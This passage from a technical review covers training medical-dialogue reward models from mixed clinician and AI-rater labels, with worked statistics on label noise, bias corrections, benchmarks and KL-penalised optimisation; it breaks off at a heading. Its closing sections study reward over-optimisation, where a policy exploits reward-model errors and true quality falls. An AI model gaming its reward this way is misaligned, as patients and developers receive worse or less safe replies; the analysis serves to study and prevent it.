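One reason to expect a smaller saving in medicine is that the experiment collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues took human labels from existing datasets, trained a reward model on them, and flipped those that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Flipping probably corrected many mistakes, since the policy trained on HH-RLHF's original human labels won only 51.0% of comparisons. But it also removed much of the disagreement that a reward model can't predict, and real clinicians' votes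 would contain plenty of it.

The other reason is that the 6% is a share of a very large dataset. Xu and colleagues ran the cycle on a random quarter of the pairs, and people labelled 24% of that quarter, which is 6% of the whole. When they used only an eighth of the data, they could not reach the same accuracy. AMIE's 2,654 dialogue pairs are too few to divide this way, and labelling 24% of them would take 637 clinician votes and cost about $5,300. For a dataset as large as HH-RLHF, labelling even 6% would cost about $80,000 at clinicians' rates.

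### Confident errors and the audit sample

RLTHF finds labels that conflict with the general pattern, so it can't find errors that are part of that pattern. Suppose the AI rater always prefers a reply that confidently diagnoses a viral infection to one that first asks about the child's breathing. The reward model learns this preference and gives these pairs high margins, so they stay in the training data as reliable examples and no clinician sees them.

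Xu and colleagues include an early check, in which people look at a sample of high-margin pairs to confirm that the AI rater has broadly understood the task. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which would be at most two of AMIE's dialogue pairs.

Automatic flipping can also make correct labels wrong. An AI rater that usually prefers longer replies might correctly reject a long one because it recommends an overdose. If the reward model has learned mainly to reward length, this label gets a strongly negative margin, and step 4 reverses it. In medicine, such exceptions can be the most important labels in the dataset, so clinicians should check at least a sample of the flips.

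An audit can catch confident errors. Clinicians label a random sample of pairs from the whole dataset, whatever their margins. If 2% of the AI labels share an error, a sample of 150 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one. Labelling the sample would take one clinician a little over six hours and cost $1,250. Where the clinician and the AI rater disagree, the clinician might be wrong, so a second clinician should review those pairs. If the disagreements share a feature, the developers can search the rest of the data for it and have the matching pairs relabelled.

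With $5,000, developers could buy 600 clinician votes. They might use 150 for the audit and divide the rest between high-risk pairs and low-margin pairs. No study has tested which division works best for medical dialogue, but the audit should come first because its results show where the other votes are most needed.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 uses human labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also combines human and AI labels in a loop, but uses the human labels to find the reward model's mistakes. Skywork AI, the Chinese company behind these general-purpose reward models, collected 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million.

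In the first stage, people label a reference set, and the developers train a reward model on AI labels and test it on that set. They then collect new pairs similar to those in the set, adding eight for each incorrect prediction, four for a correct prediction made with 60% confidence, and one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Several AI raters label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Liu and colleagues repeated this for eight rounds and collected about a million pairs.

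This method can catch a confident error that RLTHF would miss. If the reward model scores the hasty diagnosis far above the question about breathing but people chose the question, the method counts the pair as a mistake, however large the margin. This works only if the reference set contains such a pair, so the set needs to cover rare and dangerous situations.

The second stage processes the remaining millions of pairs automatically. The developers train another reward model on the human labels alone. They keep a pair's existing label only if this model and either the main reward model or the AI raters agree with it. People who checked random samples agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they flipped.

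After eight rounds, the reward model trained with human labels averaged 83.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for a version that used AI labels without human guidance. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while labels from those who also had written guidance for each pair, a search engine and AI tools improved it by 3.2 points. For medical comparisons, this suggests giving clinicians time to check guidelines and doses, although that raises the cost of each label.

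The annotators were not clinicians, and most of the data was not medical. They prioritized objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs they could not decide. A medical team that did the same would lose many pairs about when to ask for more information or refer a patient, the decisions physicians disagree on most.

Liu and colleagues estimate that they paid between $0.10 and $0.70 per human label. In their example, half of a $50,000 budget buys 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each. At $8.33 per label, the same $25,000 would buy 3,000 clinician labels. On the same budget, a medical version would have a much smaller reference set, so the choice of pairs for it would matter more.

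### What AI labels are worth when estimating a rate

Developers often need to know how often one model's replies beat another's. Clinicians' votes give an unbiased estimate, but they are scarce, and the more plentiful AI labels may be biased towards one model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine the two without carrying over the AI's bias.

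Suppose 470 pairs have labels from both physicians and an AI rater, and another 2,184 have AI labels only. These sizes match AMIE's two dialogue sets, but the percentages are invented. Physicians prefer model A in 60% of pairs and the AI rater prefers it in 65%. They agree on 83% of pairs, the median in Li and colleagues' review of medical AI raters. It is also close to the figures in *MeditronFO*, where AI raters matched unanimous clinicians on about 76% of pairs with ties included and 86% without. These percentages determine how often each combination of preferences occurs:

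| | AI prefers A | AI prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians prefer A | 54% | 6% |
| Physicians prefer B | 11% | 29% |

The combined estimate is

physicians' rate on the 470 pairs + λ × (AI's rate on the 2,184 pairs − AI's rate on the 470 pairs).

The part in brackets corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose physicians prefer A in 62% of the 470 pairs, while the AI rater prefers it in 67% of those pairs and 65% of the others. The 470 pairs are then probably a little too favourable to A, and with λ = 0.54 the estimate falls from 62% to 60.9%. The AI's leaning towards A affects both of its rates equally, so it cancels out. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, this makes the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the AI labels are biased.

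The original method used λ = 1, which can make the estimate worse if the AI labels are inaccurate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, showed how to choose the best value. For a rate, it is

λ = C / ((1 + n/N) × V),

where n is the number of pairs with both labels, N is the number with AI labels only, V is the variance of the AI labels and C is their covariance with the physicians' labels, a measure of how closely the two vary together. Here V = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and C = 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.15, so λ is 0.54. The variance of the combined estimate is

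(0.60 × 0.40 − C² / ((1 + n/N) × V)) / n,

and its square root, the standard error, is 1.8 percentage points. The last column of the next table shows how many physician labels would give the same typical error.

| Method | Bias | Standard error | Worth in physician labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | None | 2.3 points | 470 |
| AI alone, on 2,184 pairs | +5 points | 1.0 point | 92 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | None | 2.1 points | 521 |
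| Combined, λ = 0.54 | None | 1.8 points | 711 |

The AI labels alone have the smallest standard error but give the least accurate result because they are biased. In the tuned combination, they add the equivalent of 241 physician labels. That many physician labels would cost about $2,000 at the prices above, compared with $20 for AI labels on all 2,654 pairs.

Even with unlimited AI labels, the combination would be worth only about 800 physician labels, because correcting the AI's errors still takes physicians' votes. The gain also depends heavily on how often physicians and the AI rater agree. If they agreed on 75% of pairs instead of 83%, the tuned combination would be worth about 575 physician labels.

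The method also requires the 470 pairs to be a random sample of the whole set. AMIE's own pairs would not qualify, because its two dialogue sets differ in their conditions and models. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the estimates become biased when an item's chance of being labelled depends on what its label would be. They also warn against using the same data twice. If developers have adjusted the AI rater to match the 470 physician labels, its agreement on those pairs will be misleadingly high and the margin of error too small.

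Developers can still send clinicians more of the difficult pairs if they record each pair's chance of selection and weight the corrections accordingly. A pair with a 5% chance counts as 20 pairs, and one with a 50% chance counts as two. But every pair needs some chance of selection, and RLTHF gives high-margin pairs almost none, so developers can't use its human labels this way without a separate audit sample.

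Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues also calculate what share of pairs to send to the expensive rater when pairs are chosen at random from an unlimited supply and λ = 1. With this example's rates and the prices above, the best share is 4.7%, or about one pair in 21. This gives the same precision as clinicians alone for about 74% of the cost. At 75% agreement, every pair would go to clinicians under this formula, because the uncorrected AI labels would add more error than they removed.

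These figures apply to estimating a rate, not to training a reward model. The combined estimate corrects the AI's average preference but doesn't identify which of its 2,184 labels are wrong. A reward model learns from individual labels, so it would still train on the AI's mistakes unless clinicians found and replaced them or the developers gave the AI labels less weight.

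## Training one reward model on both sources

After labelling, developers have a small set of pairs compared by clinicians and a larger set compared by an AI rater. They need a loss function that lets the reward model learn from both sets without copying the AI rater's mistakes. In the formulas below, m is the reward model's margin in favour of the reply labelled as preferred, and ℓ(m) = −ln σ(m) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for that pair. Nearly all the evidence on methods for doing this comes from general chat and summarisation, so their value for medical dialogue is partly inferred.

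### Pooling all the pairs

The simplest option is to ignore the source and minimise the average of ℓ(m) over all pairs. This assumes that clinicians and the AI rater have the same preferences, apart from random error. If they do, the AI labels provide more data on those shared preferences.

If they don't, the reward model learns a compromise that depends on how many labels each source supplied. Suppose the two sources differ only in how they value length. An extra 100 words adds 0.3 to a reply's reward for clinicians and 0.8 for the AI rater. When two replies differ only by those 100 words, clinicians prefer the longer one 57% of the time and the AI rater 69%. With the sizes of AMIE's dialogue sets, 470 clinician pairs and 2,184 AI pairs, clinicians supply 17.7% of the data, and the pooled reward model values 100 words at about

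0.177 × 0.3 + 0.823 × 0.8 = 0.71.

More AI labels make this worse. With ten times as many, the value rises to 0.79.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, tested pooling on votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained a small reward model on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, and on both. Gemini agreed with the human voters on 68% of pairs. On held-out human votes about expert-level questions, the model trained only on Gemini's labels did poorly, and the model trained on both sources did no better than the one trained only on human votes.

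Neither AMIE's nor QuarkMed's developers published such a comparison, so it is unknown whether AI labels improved their reward models or made them worse.

### Weighting by source

Developers can count each clinician pair w times:

loss = (w · sum of ℓ(m) over clinician pairs + sum of ℓ(m) over AI pairs) / (w · 470 + 2,184).

The table continues the length example. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted pairs that would produce the same random error, a standard measure of how much unequal weights reduce precision.

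| Weight of a clinician pair | Learned value of 100 words | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 0.71 | 2,654 |
| 4 (as in RLTHF) | 0.57 | 1,702 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 964 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 584 |
| Clinician pairs only | 0.30 | 470 |

A weight large enough to remove most of the bias also removes most of the benefit of the AI labels. The method assumes one number can describe how much to trust the AI rater. This assumption fails if the rater judges drug interactions reliably but response length unreliably, because a single weight reduces the influence of both judgments equally.

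Driss and colleagues avoid this by learning a separate weight for every pair. They start with all weights at 1, train the reward model, and measure its loss on a small set of trusted pairs. They then calculate how a slight change in each weight would have affected that loss, adjust the weights to reduce it, and repeat. With learned weights, the mixture of human and Gemini labels gave a lower test loss than either source alone.

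The trusted set in that experiment contained 3,000 pairs, which would cost about $25,000 at the clinician price of $8.33 per comparison. A smaller set may be enough. In another experiment, on science and coding questions, Driss and colleagues used 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and added the rest to the training data. At every budget they tried, this worked better than using all the trusted pairs for just one of those purposes. For clinicians, 250 pairs would cost about $2,100.

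Learned weights can overfit the trusted set. In some runs, the loss on that set kept falling while the loss on the test set rose. In medicine, the weights could reflect the preferences of the few clinicians who labelled the trusted pairs. A weight also can't reverse a label. If the AI rater gets every pair of some kind wrong, the best weight for those pairs is zero, and the reward model has to learn about such pairs from the clinician labels alone.

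### Soft labels from 1-to-7 scores

AMIE's AI rater scored each reply from 1 to 7. A soft label keeps the size of the gap between two scores by replacing the winner with a target probability t that reply A is better:

t = σ((score of A − score of B) / T)

loss = −t · ln σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) − (1 − t) · ln σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)).

The constant T sets how strongly a one-point gap in scores affects the target t. With T = 2, scores of 7 and 2 give a target of 92%, scores of 5 and 4 give 62%, and a tie gives 50%. The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts exactly t, so a narrow win no longer trains it towards an ever larger margin.

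Developers can replace the formula with clinicians' actual choices. If clinicians agree with the AI rater on 60% of the pairs it scores one point apart, the target for a one-point gap should be 60%. If 470 clinician-judged pairs were spread evenly over the seven possible gaps, from 0 to 6, each target would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so neighbouring gaps may need to share a target.

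Using soft labels assumes that a given score gap means the same thing for every kind of question. When the AI rater prefers the worse reply, the soft label still favours that reply. For example, if the rater scores a padded reply 7 and a concise one 4, the target with T = 2 gives the padded reply a preference probability of 82%. If most pairs have tied scores, soft labels provide little training signal.

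### Correcting for random errors

In Li and colleagues' review of medical AI raters, the median agreement with experts was 83%. Suppose the remaining 17% are random errors, so that each AI label is a clinician's label with a 17% chance of having been flipped. If clinicians prefer reply A 80% of the time, the AI labels favour it

0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.17 = 69.8%

of the time. The log-odds, which the reward model learns as its margin, shrink from 1.39 to 0.84. Reply A still wins, but by less.

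Random label errors still make the trained policy worse. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a policy trained by DPO with 10% of the labels randomly flipped won 45.9% of comparisons with a policy trained on clean labels. With 30% flipped, the win rate was 34.5%.

If developers know the flip rate ε, they can recover the true preference from the observed one:

true = (observed − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.698 − 0.17) / 0.66 = 0.80.

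Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into the loss:

loss = ((1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.17, each AI label counts 1.26 times as a win for the preferred reply and −0.26 times as a win for the other. In the example, the net weight on reply A is 0.698 × 1.26 − 0.302 × 0.26, or 0.80, and the best-fitting margin returns to 1.39. Developers would use this loss for the AI pairs and the ordinary loss for the clinician pairs.

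The correction removes the average error but leaves the labels noisy. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, training needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Training therefore needs 2.3 times as many pairs at 17% flips, and almost ten times as many at 34%, the disagreement rate of the least accurate rater in Li and colleagues' review.

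In an experiment on film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, trained reward models with different losses, and optimised a policy against each with PPO. The average true reward was 0.99 with clean labels. With flipped labels, it was 0.78 using the ordinary loss and 0.94 using the corrected loss. These were ideal conditions, because the flips were random and the researchers gave the method the exact flip rate.

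The same experiment included a similar-looking loss, (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m), usually called conservative or label-smoothed. It scored 0.87, so it helped, but it guards against overconfidence and does not undo the flips. In the example, it would lower the fitted preference from 69.8% to 63.1%, further from the true 80%.

The corrected loss on any single pair falls without a lower limit as the margin grows, so a large network can keep reducing it by memorising the training pairs. Developers need to stop training when the loss on held-out clinician pairs stops improving.

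Correcting for the AI rater's errors also requires the right flip rate, ε, and the raw rate of disagreement with clinicians overstates it. Suppose clinicians split 80% to 20% on a pair, and the AI rater splits the same way when asked repeatedly. The AI rater makes no errors relative to clinicians as a group, yet it disagrees with a randomly chosen clinician 32% of the time. Setting ε to 0.32 would change the 80% preference to 133%, which is impossible, and the fitted margin would grow without limit. It is safer to try several values of ε and keep the one that best predicts held-out clinician votes.

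### When errors depend on the reply

The correction can do harm if the errors are systematic. Suppose the AI rater mislabels 30% of the pairs in which the shorter reply is better but only 4% of those in which the longer one is. If each kind makes up half of the data, its overall error rate is again 17%. When clinicians are evenly split on a pair, the AI labels favour the longer reply

0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 63%

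of the time. Correcting with a single rate of 17% turns this 63% into 70%, so it strengthens the length bias.

A correction with two rates gives the right answer, (0.63 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.04) = 50%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives weights for this case, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair. More flexible corrections need more information about where the errors are, which in a medical project has to come from clinicians.

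Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, take that information from pairs with both kinds of label. The AI rater labels the clinicians' pairs too, which would cost less than $4 for 470 pairs. The loss is then

average of ℓ over the AI pairs − average over the clinician pairs of (ℓ with the AI label − ℓ with the clinician's label).

This applies the idea behind prediction-powered inference to training. The second term measures how far the AI labels distort the loss, and subtracting it removes the distortion on average. In the length example, the AI pairs alone give a value of 0.8 per 100 words. The clinician pairs show that this is 0.5 too high, so the corrected loss gives about 0.3, however many AI labels there are.

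When the clinician and the AI rater agree on a pair, the two losses in the second term cancel. When they disagree, their difference is exactly the margin in favour of the clinician's choice. At 83% agreement, the whole correction would therefore come from about 80 of the 470 pairs. A large network could memorise those 80 pairs and remain biased everywhere else.

Xia and colleagues tested the method with DPO, which uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model. For summarisation, they biased an AI rater toward longer summaries and used Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of human raters. The biased rater agreed with Haiku on 63% of pairs. The table shows how often Haiku preferred the trained policy's summaries to reference summaries, by the share of pairs that Haiku labelled.

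| Share with Haiku's labels | Pooled labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

The figure was 81.6% with Haiku's labels on every pair, so the correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap at a share of 20%. A different judge, GPT-6 Luna, also chose the corrected policy's summaries more often. The gain was smaller on single-turn dialogue, from 57.0% to 59.7%, each with a margin of error of 1.9 points.

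The method assumes that the clinician pairs resemble the AI pairs. If different models wrote the replies in the two sets, as in AMIE's dialogue data, developers have to reweight the clinician pairs to match the AI pairs. Xia and colleagues estimated such weights with a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets, and the weighting raised the summarisation result from 74.0% to 74.6%.

### Separate terms and output heads

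Another approach is to let the reward model represent the difference between the sources. A constant offset for each source would cancel within every pair, so the extra term has to depend on something that differs between the two replies, such as length:

margin for source s = r(x, A) − r(x, B) + b · (length of A − length of B).

Developers fix b at zero for clinicians and learn it for the AI rater. In the running example, b comes out at 0.5 and the shared reward r keeps the clinicians' 0.3. Developers drop the extra term before reinforcement learning. r still learns from the AI labels about everything except length. This method works well for biases that developers can name and measure, but it does not correct biases they have not thought of.

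Separate output heads are more general. The two sources share the body of the network, but each source's labels train a separate final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a reward. Reinforcement learning uses only the clinicians' head. The method assumes that clinicians and the AI rater notice similar features but weigh them differently. The clinicians' head can easily overfit, because a typical final layer has several thousand parameters and there are only 470 clinician pairs. Penalizing the difference between the heads helps by keeping the clinicians' head close to the AI rater's except where the clinician labels provide enough evidence for a difference.

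### What a single reward loses when raters differ

The clinicians may also disagree with each other. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) proves that if preferences come from several groups with different rewards, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that neither more data nor a larger network can remove. For example, if half of the raters prefer reply A 80% of the time and the other half prefer it 20% of the time, the best single prediction is 50%, with an average loss of 0.69. A model given each rater's group would have a loss of 0.50.

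MiCRo replaces the single reward with several heads and a router, a small network that sets the weight of each head for a given prompt. Its loss for a pair is

−ln( sum over heads k of: weight of head k for x × σ(margin under head k) ).

The training data needs no group labels. The heads specialise because that lowers the loss, and a second term in the loss penalises relying on one head. The router is then trained to choose between heads using a small set of examples, about 50 per criterion, that state what the user wants.

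Shen and colleagues tested this on pairs judged by named criteria, such as clarity or humour. The single reward model averaged 66% accuracy, with only 42% on factual accuracy and 33% on scientific rigour. MiCRo averaged 82%, with 86% and 81% on those two criteria. However, the training set mixed judgments on all the criteria and left out pairs on which the criteria agreed, so its labels often contradicted each other. When trained on a large general preference dataset, the single model reached 80% and MiCRo 81%. Conflict between raters does reduce a single model's accuracy, but the size of the loss depends on how much the raters in the data conflict.

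Developers also need to know which group each rater belongs to. In the example above, a mixture without that information still predicts 50%. For clinicians and AI raters, the source is on record, so developers can assign the heads directly. For consultants and residents, whose votes on AMIE's ophthalmology answers went in opposite directions, they can do this only if they recorded each rater's grade. They also have to decide whose preferences the policy should follow, because no loss function can determine that.

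### Why source and task must not coincide

Separate terms and heads work only if both sources label some of the same kinds of pairs. Suppose clinicians label only treatment plans, and in their labels 100 extra words add 0.3 to the reward. The AI rater labels only chat replies, and in its labels they add 0.8. The AI rater may have a length bias, or longer replies may really be more useful in chat. The data fit both explanations equally well, so fitting a head for each source doesn't show which part of the difference to discard.

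A third measurement can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the task. If the AI rater also labels the treatment plans and again values 100 words at 0.8, the difference comes from the source. If it values them at 0.3, the difference comes from the task. Having the AI rater label every pair the clinicians labelled costs almost nothing. Getting clinician labels for tasks that only the AI rater has labelled, such as AMIE's exam explanations, is harder because it takes clinicians' time.

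### AI labels first, clinician labels last

Developers can also train in two stages, first on the AI labels and then on the clinicians'. This changes only the order of the training data, not the loss. Developers hope the model will learn general quality from the AI labels, then get the details right by training on the clinicians' labels.

The result depends on how long the second stage lasts. In the length example, the reward model starts this stage with a value of 0.8 per 100 words, and training on the clinician labels moves it towards 0.3. Much of the bias remains if developers stop early, but if they train for too long, the model memorises the 470 pairs and may lose what only the AI labels taught, such as how to judge conversations about uncommon diseases.

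Driss and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the second stage may never fully remove the bias. They analyse a linear model with more features than trusted examples. The first stage trains on slightly biased labels and gives some weight to an irrelevant feature. The second stage makes the smallest change that fits the trusted examples, and much of that change falls on accidental features of those few examples. Part of the unwanted weight therefore survives, however large the first dataset was. Using the trusted examples instead to select which biased data to train on makes the error vanish as the biased dataset grows.

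The proof assumes a perfect search over all possible selections and a dataset in which half the labels are correct, so it does not predict how a real reward model would behave. But the failure it describes is plausible for a network with billions of parameters and a few hundred clinician labels. Mixing some AI pairs into the second stage limits forgetting, and checking the model regularly against held-out clinician pairs shows when to stop training.

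### Testing the reward model

All of these methods have settings, such as w, T or ε, that developers can choose only by testing against clinicians' judgments. Developers need one set of clinician-labelled pairs to choose the settings and another for the final test. Each patient case should go entirely into one set, because pairs about the same patient share details that a network can memorise.

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model scores the clinicians' choice higher. Its maximum is below 100%. If each clinician would choose reply A 80% of the time, even a perfect reward model matches only 80% of single votes. Using majority votes raises the maximum, and reporting how often one clinician matches the majority of the others gives a fair standard for judging the model.

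Average accuracy over both sources can hide weak agreement with clinicians. A reward model that matches 85% of 2,184 AI labels and 65% of 470 clinician labels has an overall accuracy of 81%, although it has mostly learned to imitate the AI rater. Accuracy by specialty is just as important but takes more data to measure. With 300 test pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. For a specialty with 30 of those pairs, it is about 14 points.

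To detect length bias, developers can report accuracy separately for pairs where clinicians preferred the longer reply, pairs where they preferred the shorter one, and pairs with replies of nearly equal length. A model that always picks the longer reply would score 100%, 0% and about 50%. Overall accuracy would obscure this bias because human voters chose the shorter reply in only 40% of the Arena pairs that Driss and colleagues used.

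Calibration measures how closely the model's predicted probabilities match how often clinicians choose each reply. Developers check this by grouping test pairs by predicted probability and counting the clinicians' choices in each group. If clinicians choose a reply 80% of the time when the model predicts 70%, the model's margins are too small, an effect that random label errors would produce. Multiplying all margins by a constant fixes this without changing which reply scores higher. A biased model can look well calibrated overall while its predictions are too high for long replies and too low for short ones, so developers should also check calibration by length.

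### PRMB and other published tests

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant public test for medical dialogue. It uses 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured form of psychotherapy, with six sessions per case. The cases come from the American Psychological Association, textbooks and a synthetic dataset. Each of the 6,948 test pairs contains the counsellor's original reply, labelled as the better one by default, and a reply from a language model instructed to make a subtle mistake, such as not listening or weakening the client's hope.

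Unlike PrivMedChat's developer, Zhou and colleagues checked their default labels. Three licensed CBT practitioners compared 200 of the pairs and individually chose the intended winner in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. Their majority vote matched the intended winner in 96%. The labels are therefore mostly right, at least when the losing reply contains a deliberate mistake.

The table shows some of the 16 models. In the harder test, a model has to prefer the counsellor's reply to all four flawed replies.

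| Model | One flawed reply | Four flawed replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, as AI rater | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, as AI rater | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 70.5% | 39.5% |

The best reward model therefore did about as well as the practitioner who agreed least with the labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the lower scores in the second column that pairwise tests overestimate reward models. Part of the drop is expected, since guessing succeeds 50% of the time with one flawed reply and 20% with four. But reinforcement learning compares many possible replies, so the harder test is closer to how developers will use the model.

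Six of the best models averaged 86% accuracy on pairs in which the therapist openly misbehaved, for example by judging the client, but 79% when the harm was an effect of treatment, such as lost motivation. Accuracy was only about 65% for setting the agenda and defining the goals of therapy.

The authorship shortcut may inflate these scores, because a language model wrote every losing reply. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of extreme length, but this removes only one clue to who wrote a reply. They also report that a model's rank on PRMB predicts how well it selects replies for a chatbot (rank correlation 0.70). However, they judged the selected replies by their similarity to the counsellor's text, which PRMB also treats as the right answer.

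*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the authorship clue because AI models wrote both replies in every pair. Three general practitioners compared the replies on six qualities in 1,026 cases, each a single question about a medical image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the better small open models, matched the physicians' judgments 65% of the time, while some models built for medicine barely beat chance. Qwen's agreement with the physicians ranged from 56% to 72% across 13 organ systems, but with at most 80 cases per system, much of this range could be due to chance. The 32 models tested were mainly general image-reading models acting as raters, and the questions involved no conversation, so the results are weak evidence about reward models for dialogue.

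Neither test measures whether a reward model adapts to a particular patient's needs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this outside medicine with prompts that call for a certain style, such as a precise legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models scored the suitable reply higher in 70% of pairs and ranked it first among four replies 49% of the time. A medical version could check whether the reward model gives higher scores to plain language for a worried parent and to technical detail for a nurse.

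Developers could also use a clinician-labelled test set to measure what mixing the sources achieves. They could train the same starting model on the clinician pairs alone, the AI pairs alone, the pooled pairs and one of the corrected mixtures, then compare the four reward models on fresh pairs without training any policy. The clinicians' time would cost about $7,500 for 300 test pairs with three votes on each. If two of the models disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, the test could detect a difference in accuracy of about six percentage points.

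## Optimising the dialogue model against the reward

A reward model that matches clinicians on 80% of test pairs still ranks the wrong reply first in the other 20%. How much these mistakes affect the trained policy depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

### How β turns a small error into behaviour

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two replies to the feverish child's parent. The safer reply's true reward is 0.1 higher than the other's, but its learned reward is 0.1 lower. A small bias is enough to cause this error. The pooled reward model in the length example overvalues 100 extra words by 0.41, so it would make the error if the other reply were about 50 words longer.

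When two replies start out equally likely, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

P(safer reply) = σ( (r(x, safer reply) − r(x, other reply)) / β ).

| β | Safer reply, under the learned reward | Safer reply, under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

At β = 1, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model, so the policy gives each reply as often as the reward model predicts raters will prefer it. The reward model's prediction for this pair is off by only five percentage points, too small an error for a test on a few hundred pairs to detect. At β = 0.02, the same error makes the policy give the less safe reply 99 times out of 100.

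A large β also has a drawback, because at β = 1 even a perfect reward model would barely change the policy. Good supervised fine-tuning helps, but only while the penalty is fairly strong. If the starting model assigns the safer reply four times the probability of the other, the policy still produces the safer reply 60% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 3% of the time at β = 0.02.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so developers who rescale a reward model's margins to calibrate it need to choose β again. In practice, training usually stops before the policy reaches this optimum.

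### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a policy's quality changes as optimisation moves it further from its starting point. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell.

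Their formulas use the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The gain in true quality is then

gain = d · (a − b · d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a / 2b and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d · (a − b · ln d), which bends downwards more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the result for 60,000.

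In these experiments, adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve true quality at a given KL divergence. Bhujel calls the constraint critical in medicine for preventing reward hacking and losses of safety. It limits the damage, but Gao and colleagues' result suggests that it does not lead to better replies within the allowed divergence. They caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

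They also show why random error alone probably doesn't explain the fall in quality. If the learned reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher reward still means higher true quality on average, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in reward. If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, for example, quality rises on average by three quarters of the gain in reward. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as a systematic one. For a mixture of clinician and AI labels, this suggests that random disagreement among clinicians mainly makes optimisation less effective, while an AI rater's consistent bias can make the policy worse.

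Over-optimisation also affects DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. A correction for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

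Labelling the reference answer as the winner by default adds a further risk. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) studies models that answer questions about medical images, trained using DPO with such labels. The trained model matched the references' length and became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

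A newer study links the safe distance to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√( min(ln M, K) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

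The allowed KL divergence should grow with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times the data supports an increase of about 2.3. For AMIE's data, which has 2,654 dialogue pairs, a tenfold increase would raise the achievable gain by only 14%. The formula gives only the rate of growth, because the exact limit also depends on how informative the labelled pairs are about new prompts.

All the labels in that study came from the model that defined true quality, with at most random noise added. AI labels with a consistent bias carry less information about what clinicians want, so a developer who counts every AI label in M would probably set the KL limit too high.

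### Over-optimisation in clinical counselling

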